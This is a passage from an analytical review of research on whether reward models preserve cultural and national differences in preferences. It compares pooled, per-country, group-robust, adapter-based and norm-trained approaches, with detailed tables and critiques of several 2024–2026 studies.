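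DPL could show that a response about religious upbringing is controversial, but not whether the dispute is between countries, between generations or between careless raters. It also predicts each response's range of scores separately, so it doesn't record that the people who like the secular response are the ones who dislike the religious one. Someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreement. The cautious rule works well against jailbreaks, where one side of the dispute is about safety. In disputes about values, it would again favour a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes.

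### What the data from many countries show

People's values differ between countries, and a reward model could lose those differences. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) a person came from, using only their answers to a survey of values. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, that accuracy comes from combining many answers, and a single choice between two responses is much weaker evidence of a person's country.

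In the workshop paper *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a pooled reward model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, on 21,474 pairs of responses from PRISM participants in all countries. It correctly predicted 64 per cent of the choices of 278 participants who weren't in the training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version less than a tenth of the size was about three percentage points less accurate.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* comes closest to comparing one model for everyone with one per country. It took two existing reward models trained on general preference data and fine-tuned a copy of each on PRISM ratings from a single country. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of other people in that country before and after fine-tuning.

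| Country | OpenAssistant (small, older) | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% → 60.0% | 63.6% → 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% → 61.8% | 63.4% → 61.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% → 62.6% | 61.6% → 65.7% |
| Australia | 59.6% → 59.9% | 66.2% → 65.0% |
| Mexico | 51.6% → 60.9% | 51.6% → 52.2% |
| Israel | 63.0% → 66.0% | 62.7% → 62.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% → 63.6% | 68.8% → 69.6% |
| Average | 58.6% → 62.1% | 62.6% → 62.9% |

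The weaker model gained 3.6 points on average, and the stronger one gained almost nothing. If the general models had been averaging away large national differences, training on a country's own ratings should have helped both. Even the weaker model's gain may not reflect national preferences, because neither general model had been trained on PRISM. Fine-tuning would also teach a model what PRISM's conversations are like and what English-speaking crowdworkers tend to choose, wherever they live. Separating the two effects would require training on the same number of PRISM ratings from other countries, which the study didn't do.

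*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* also looked separately at the pairs where people in a country disagreed with the general model. After fine-tuning, the OpenAssistant model was right on only 27 per cent of these. Combined with the overall accuracy, this means that out of every 100 pairs, fine-tuning corrected about 11 and introduced errors in about 8. The researchers caution that some of the disagreements may be raters' mistakes rather than cultural preferences. It is hard to tell the two apart with so few people per country.

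### Values that don't come from the raters

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. The Llama-based models scored words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. In one pair, the same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, yet the Gemma-based model's top answers were versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model's were versions of "Freedom".

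The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of it took around 100,000 pairs, and a model based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. PRISM supplied Raj with about 27,000 pairs, so a reward model trained on PRISM alone would probably keep much of its starting model's preferences. These tests used single words, and nobody has shown that the difference between Llama and Gemma matches a difference between countries. But the contrast between individual achievement and ties to others is close to what several of the cultural surveys measure.

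*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found a similar pattern with opinions. It tested reward models on PRISM and on a set of American survey questions, and how closely the scores matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the demographic group. But the groups matched best and worst were largely the same across models, with a rank correlation of 0.67 on the American questions. Changing the starting model may therefore improve the match for everyone without changing which groups it matches worst. Recruiting more raters may have the same result if their ratings are too few to outweigh what the model already contains.

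### The case for pooling

Much of what raters judge isn't cultural. People everywhere tend to prefer a response that answers the question, gets the facts right and doesn't ramble, and a reward model learns this better from 20,000 choices than from 400. Theory supports pooling these judgments, since Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if raters' differences are random variation of the same kind for every response. Pooling goes wrong when the variation is concentrated in certain responses, as with the religious and secular ones.

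*HelpSteer3-Preference* offers some evidence that judgements of quality carry over between languages. A reward model trained only on its multilingual section scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, a test covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. This was the highest score among the Bradley–Terry models. One trained on the English sections scored 79.9 per cent but did better on a second test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* didn't test whether the multilingual model fitted the values of people who speak those languages, and RM-Bench can't show this.

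Raj's study supports pooling in a different way. It adjusted the pooled model's output to how each participant used the 0–100 scale. The adjustment combined the person's own ratings with everyone else's, and the weight on the person's own ratings was:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much people actually differ, and V is how uncertain the estimate for this person is. Someone with few ratings has a large V, so the method relies mostly on the group. The typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one shared adjustment for everybody, 23.7 with a separate adjustment for each person, and 23.3 with a combination of the two. Separate adjustments needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared one, while the combination was more accurate than the shared one with five.

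Region, age, education, politics and fluency in English explained little of how people used the scale. Gender was the only characteristic with a statistically significant effect, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. But adjusting for how someone uses the scale almost never changes which of two responses the model scores higher, so these results don't show whether people in different regions want different responses. The combination also made predictions worse for 28 per cent of participants. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings furthest towards the average, and that these people may disproportionately come from populations the dataset already underrepresents.

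The strongest evidence that countries share many preferences is that a model does worse when training leaves the shared ones out. In the study of seven countries, the OpenAssistant model averaged 62.1 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning on all of a country's ratings, but 46.9 per cent, worse than guessing, after fine-tuning on only those that contradicted the general model. *PAFO* (2026) treats a reward model trained on everyone's data as a model of the majority, but still uses it as the starting point for a minority group's own model.

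## Can reward models be trained to keep cultural differences?

An ordinary reward model has no information about who is judging. Researchers have tried to fix this by training a separate model for each country, by telling one model about the rater, and by giving extra weight to whichever group the model serves worst. In tests against real people's choices, the gains over simpler training ranged from nothing to about 8 percentage points. Gains were larger in tests where language models wrote or judged the answers.

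### What each option needs

The simplest option is to fine-tune a separate copy of a general reward model on each country's ratings. The developer only needs to know where each rater lives and which country's model to use for a given user. But each copy learns only from its own country's ratings, and even PRISM has enough for only a few countries. Every new country requires more ratings and another model.

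A developer can instead add the rater's country, or a fuller profile, to the input of a single model. That model can learn shared preferences from all raters and still give different scores for different groups. It can also use ratings from similar groups to estimate the preferences of a group with few ratings. However, the developer needs a profile for every rater and, later, for every user. The model may also make little use of the added information, as the survey-trained models of Cao and colleagues did.

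Training for the worst-served group means optimizing the reward model for the ratings of whichever group it currently fits worst, instead of for the average rating. This requires a group label on every rating and enough ratings from each group to measure how badly the model fits it. Someone also has to choose the groups, and treating Nigerians as one group would not by itself protect a minority within Nigeria.

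### Training for the worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied this idea to DPO. Group robust preference optimisation shares its initials, GRPO, with group-relative policy optimisation, but the two are unrelated. The group robust version makes this quantity as small as possible:

Loss = the largest, over all groups, of the average DPO loss on that group's ratings

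Suppose 70 per cent of raters always choose a secular response over a religious one, and the other 30 per cent always choose the religious one. A reward model trained in the ordinary way, without group labels, predicts a 70 per cent chance that a rater will choose the secular response. The loss is then 0.36 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority. A model trained to minimise the loss of the worst-served group predicts 50 per cent, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. This reduces the minority's loss, but the average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.69, and the model no longer favours either response.

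Ramesh and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by also adding the group to the prompt. The model can then favour the secular response for one group and the religious response for the other, and both losses can fall close to zero. The worst-group rule then only has to correct for some groups having less data or being harder to learn.

In practice, the method gives each group a weight and updates it throughout training. Each time the model sees a rating from group g, the group's weight changes as follows:

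new weight = old weight × exp(η × loss × N / N_g)

Here η controls how fast the weights change, N is the total number of ratings and N_g is the number from the group. The last factor keeps small groups from being disadvantaged just because their ratings come up less often. The method then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and uses the group's weight to set how much the model changes.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2B, a small open model, using questions from GlobalOpinionQA and answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained it with a variant of DPO that is less likely to push probabilities to extremes. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries.

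Two of the five countries started behind and received most of the extra weight. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most questions, 712 compared with China's 309, so giving more weight to small datasets wouldn't have helped it.

The experiment provides little information about disagreement within a country, because the researchers used the country's most common answer to each question as the chosen response and a random other option as the rejected one.

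Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group rule can be too conservative and lower average performance, and they propose a setting that balances worst-group performance against average performance. They also say the method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. Noisy ratings could also be a problem. If one country's raters contradict each other, its loss will stay high whatever the model does, and the method will keep giving that country more weight.

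### Separate adapters for different people

*CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model separate parts for different groups. It keeps the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fixed and trains eight small add-ons called adapters. The system turns a person's profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and converts that sentence into a list of numbers. A small network called a router combines these numbers with the model's internal representation of the text and selects two adapters for each token.

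CUMA addresses the same problem by training the language model rather than a reward model. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The survey distance is a Wasserstein distance, so lower is better. On Community Alignment, the model had to identify which of four responses a person had chosen. The PRISM column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's responses to the starting model's.

| Method | Survey answers predicted | Survey distance | Community Alignment choices predicted | PRISM win rate |
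|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 0.385 | 31.2% | – |
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 34.9% | 0.286 | 32.8% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 45.5% | 0.223 | 49.5% | 65.2% |
| HydraLoRA: adapters selected by text alone | 45.4% | 0.279 | 52.8% | 70.4% |
| CUMA | 50.6% | 0.188 | 57.2% | 76.8% |

The survey and Community Alignment results are the most convincing, because real people supplied the answers. A smaller version of CUMA also beat HydraLoRA on both, despite having fewer trainable weights, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain.

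The PRISM result is weaker evidence because GPT-4o supplied the reward during training, by judging which response better suited the user's profile, and then judged the test in a similar way. But five annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of 100 cases, and the comparison methods had the same training reward. CUMA's lead over fine-tuning all weights was also almost as large after DPO, which used people's recorded choices instead. Training on the judge's preferences therefore doesn't explain the lead, though the test results still depend on GPT-4o's judgments of what a Thai Buddhist, for example, would want.

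Sun and colleagues attribute their results to "mean collapse", in which one shared set of weights produces a midpoint that suits nobody. Their proof represents the model's output as a single bell curve, which can have only one peak. But a language model can assign high probabilities to two opposite answers, and it can answer differently for different profiles, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning must fail.

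Their experiments also suggest that separate adapters are only part of the explanation. Survey accuracy fell from 50.6 to 47.1 per cent when the router no longer received the profile. It fell to 44.3 per cent when the router kept the profile but a generic instruction replaced it in the prompt. Describing the person in the prompt seems to matter more than using the profile to select an adapter.

CUMA also did better than HydraLoRA on profiles left out of training, with survey accuracy of 48.1 per cent compared with 36.2 per cent. The paper describes this as generalising to unseen cultures, but a new profile may just be a new combination of familiar characteristics. The researchers acknowledge that in real use a profile may be missing, wrong or too private to collect.

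### Filtering and weighting a country's ratings

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, a workshop paper from June 2026, presents a method intended to improve on plain fine-tuning for one country. The method uses a global reward model, trained on general preference data, to pick out which of the country's ratings to focus on.

The method first filters the pairs of responses that raters compared. For each pair, the global model estimates the probability that the rater's choice is the better response, and the method keeps the pair only if that probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps only the pairs where the global model scores the rejected response higher. The researchers reason that the other pairs contain widely shared preferences that the global model already captures.

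It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

Weight = min(exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β), 1)

The two r's are the global model's scores for the responses that the rater chose and rejected, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. During training, the method multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the pair by this weight. With β = 1, the weights are:

| Global model's probability for the rater's choice | Weight |
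|---|---|
| 50% or more | 1 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.01 |

Filtering selects disagreements with the global model, but weighting then removes most of the influence of the strongest ones. The remaining influence comes mostly from pairs on which the global model was unsure.

The paper's definition of a "divergent" preference contradicts its explanation of the term. It defines a preference as divergent when the global model gives a high probability to the response the rater chose, which would mean that the model and the rater agree. It then explains this as the global model strongly preferring the response the rater rejected. The weight formula matches the explanation, so the definition probably has the two responses reversed.

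### How much does the method gain?

The next table shows average results across seven PRISM countries, with the small OpenAssistant reward model as the starting point. The last two columns show how many of the global model's errors each method corrected, and how many new ones it introduced, per 100 pairs. These figures can be calculated from the paper's accuracy results for each country.

| Training | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where the global model disagreed with raters | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
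|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.55% | 0% | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning on the country's ratings | 62.12% | 27.37% | 11 | 8 |
| Filtering only | 46.87% | 63.01% | 26 | 38 |
| Weighting only | 61.13% | 18.21% | 8 | 5 |
| Filtering and weighting, standard settings | 62.72% | 40.57% | 17 | 13 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.42% | 28.69% | 12 | 7 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points over the baseline comes from one country, Mexico, where the standard settings scored 67.65 per cent and plain fine-tuning scored 60.93. With the tuned settings, the gain in Mexico was 2.5 points. The average gain over plain fine-tuning was 1.3 points, and accuracy fell slightly in Chile and New Zealand.

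Even 1.3 points may be an overestimate. The researchers put 15 per cent of each country's participants in the test set, or about 8 to 13 people per country. The paper's error bars reflect only repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change with different people. The paper also doesn't describe separate data for choosing the settings, and it compares thresholds by accuracy on what appears to be the same test set.

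The tuned threshold was 0.7, which includes pairs where the global model mildly agreed with the rater. The method then kept 58 per cent of the pairs, up from 41 per cent with a threshold of 0.5. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen pairs, with the same weighting, gave an average accuracy of 60.3 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for the method's selection in that experiment, so the choice of pairs seems to matter. But on the pairs that set a country apart, the tuned method did hardly better than plain fine-tuning, and about half of its overall gain came from introducing fewer errors elsewhere.

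The method did not improve the stronger reward model, Tülu 3 8B. The global version scored 62.6 per cent without country-specific training, while filtering and weighting together scored 61.4 per cent with the standard settings and 61.8 per cent with the tuned ones. Weighting alone scored 63.0 per cent, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

The results looked much better on GlobalOpinionQA, where the similarity between the OpenAssistant model's scores and people's survey answers rose from about 83 to 92 per cent for Chile, Mexico and Canada, though it fell slightly for Australia. But the researchers tested only countries where their method had done best on PRISM, and they didn't report results for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Three quite different countries improved by almost the same amount, which suggests that training mainly changed how the model spreads its scores in general, rather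 than teaching it each country's opinions.

### Does weighting remove noise or culture?

The researchers trust strong disagreements less because a rater who contradicts a confident global model may have made a mistake, and because a model that learns too much from extreme preferences may become biased. Both concerns are reasonable, but people also disagree strongly when a question matters to them, and the size of the disagreement can't show which explanation is right.

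The results suggest that weighting removes some noise and some useful signal. Weighting alone introduced fewer errors than plain fine-tuning but also corrected fewer, and overall accuracy was one point lower. If the strong disagreements had been only noise, reducing their influence should have raised accuracy.

The paper's examples are consistent with this. One of the most extreme disagreements involves a response about cheesecake that ends in stray computer code, which a rater is very unlikely to have preferred for cultural reasons. Another involves a response describing "the National party" as being for white middle-aged people. The researchers label this an unwarranted opinion, but a rater might well have liked it because of local politics.

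PRISM contains better evidence of noise than the method uses, namely the gap between a rater's scores for two responses. One Chilean participant scored two responses about cheating in exams at 94 and 93, which is barely a preference, yet the pair received a weight of 0.5. A Canadian participant scored two responses about Nietzsche at 92 and 52, and that pair received a weight of only 0.25. Using the gap would help to separate careless ratings from strong convictions.

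### Can a reward model recognise what suits a culture?

Other researchers have tried to teach one reward model what is appropriate in many cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts. The prompts cover ten cultures, each associated with a language, and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use, such as idioms. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the right response out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

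Language models wrote all the responses. The researchers gave strong models a reference about the culture to produce the right responses, and supplied a reference that didn't match to produce the wrong ones. Three people checked 200 sets for each culture, with more than 80 per cent agreement, and GPT-4o checked the whole benchmark.

The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5 per cent, and values were the hardest area. But because of how the researchers made the wrong responses, a reward model may sometimes succeed by detecting that a response describes the wrong culture, even if it cannot judge between two plausible views from the right culture.

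CARB scores seem to help predict how well a reward model will train a language model for cultural tasks. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, then tested the copies on these tasks. CARB scores explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in performance, while a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent. GPT-4o judged the open-ended tasks.

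Zhang and colleagues also found that weaker reward models relied on surface features. Their scores changed more when the researchers translated a response, reworded it or removed the name of the culture than when they changed the cultural fact it depended on. Training a language model with such a reward model might teach it to mention a culture more often without making its advice more suitable.

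The Think-as-Locals method trains a reward model to write criteria for what would suit the culture before it chooses a response. Training rewards the model for choosing correctly and for writing criteria that make the correct choice more likely. The table shows accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and of M-RewardBench, the general multilingual benchmark.

| Starting model | CARB | M-RewardBench |
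|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6% → 78.8% | 77.1% → 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.6% → 82.1% | 80.4% → 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.4% → 84.3% | 86.0% → 89.5% |

Much of the improvement on CARB probably comes from the training data. An existing method for training reward models to reason reached 75.5 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model when the researchers retrained it under comparable conditions. Think-as-Locals scored about 3 points higher.

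### Judging behaviour in everyday situations

In *CRISP* (September 2026), Yuan, Ye and colleagues trained a reward model for situations where a cultural norm matters but nobody mentions it. They collected about 1,600 norms from existing datasets and had language models turn them into 4,192 short scenarios from 19 cultures. In one, someone receives a gift at a farewell party in a German workplace, where the norm is to open it in front of everyone.

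Several language models answered the scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the norm as a reference. The researchers used these scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then trained reward models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on the pairs. The training used no ratings from people in the 19 cultures.

The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 16 answers to a scenario. On NormCompass, their own set of 222 test scenarios, a random choice scored 3.60 on average, the 4-billion-parameter CRISP model scored 3.92, and the best general reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 3.83. On CultureForest, a separate benchmark, CRISP scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for a random choice, and all seven general reward models did slightly worse than random. In the farewell scenario, general models favoured a polite answer that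 left the gift unopened.

They then used the larger CRISP model to train language models. In some runs, they added a "norm check", in which another model rewarded answers whose reasoning identified the relevant norm.

| Language model | NormCompass: before | With CRISP | With norm check | CultureForest: before | With CRISP | With norm check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.86 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
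| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.01 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 | 3.02 | 3.09 | 39.9 | 51.8 | 53.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored both the training answers and the NormCompass test, so part of the gain on that test may come from learning what that model scores highly. In a human check, its scores agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another. This supports using it to apply a written norm, but doesn't show that the norm itself is right. The CultureForest results are more independent but mixed. The weakest language model improved a lot, while Qwen3-8B didn't improve. Its score fell slightly with the norm check, which the researchers attribute mainly to badly formatted answers.

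### The risk of stereotyping people by country

Training a separate reward model for each country keeps Americans from outvoting Mexicans. But the model for Mexico still has to combine the ratings of Mexicans who disagree, so other Mexicans can still outvote a religious minority there.

Training a model to give a country's typical answer could make things worse for people who are unusual in their own country. A German who prefers to open gifts in private gets worse advice from a model trained to give the typical German answer. Such people are common, since the Europeans Wightman and colleagues studied varied considerably within each country. Yuan and colleagues caution against using their data or reward model to make assumptions about individuals based on cultural identity.

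Adding age and religion to the profile, as CUMA does, allows for more variety but can also produce more specific stereotypes. Tests of how well a response fits the group won't detect these stereotypes.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* warns that treating countries as uniform can hide minorities within them, and that the same techniques could help someone tailor propaganda to a region. It also describes methods that learn from an individual's choices. One, PAL, represents each person as a mixture of several typical sets of preferences and can adapt to a new user from a few examples. Such methods avoid assuming that someone from Chile wants a Chilean answer, but researchers have tested them mostly on artificial data or preferences between images.
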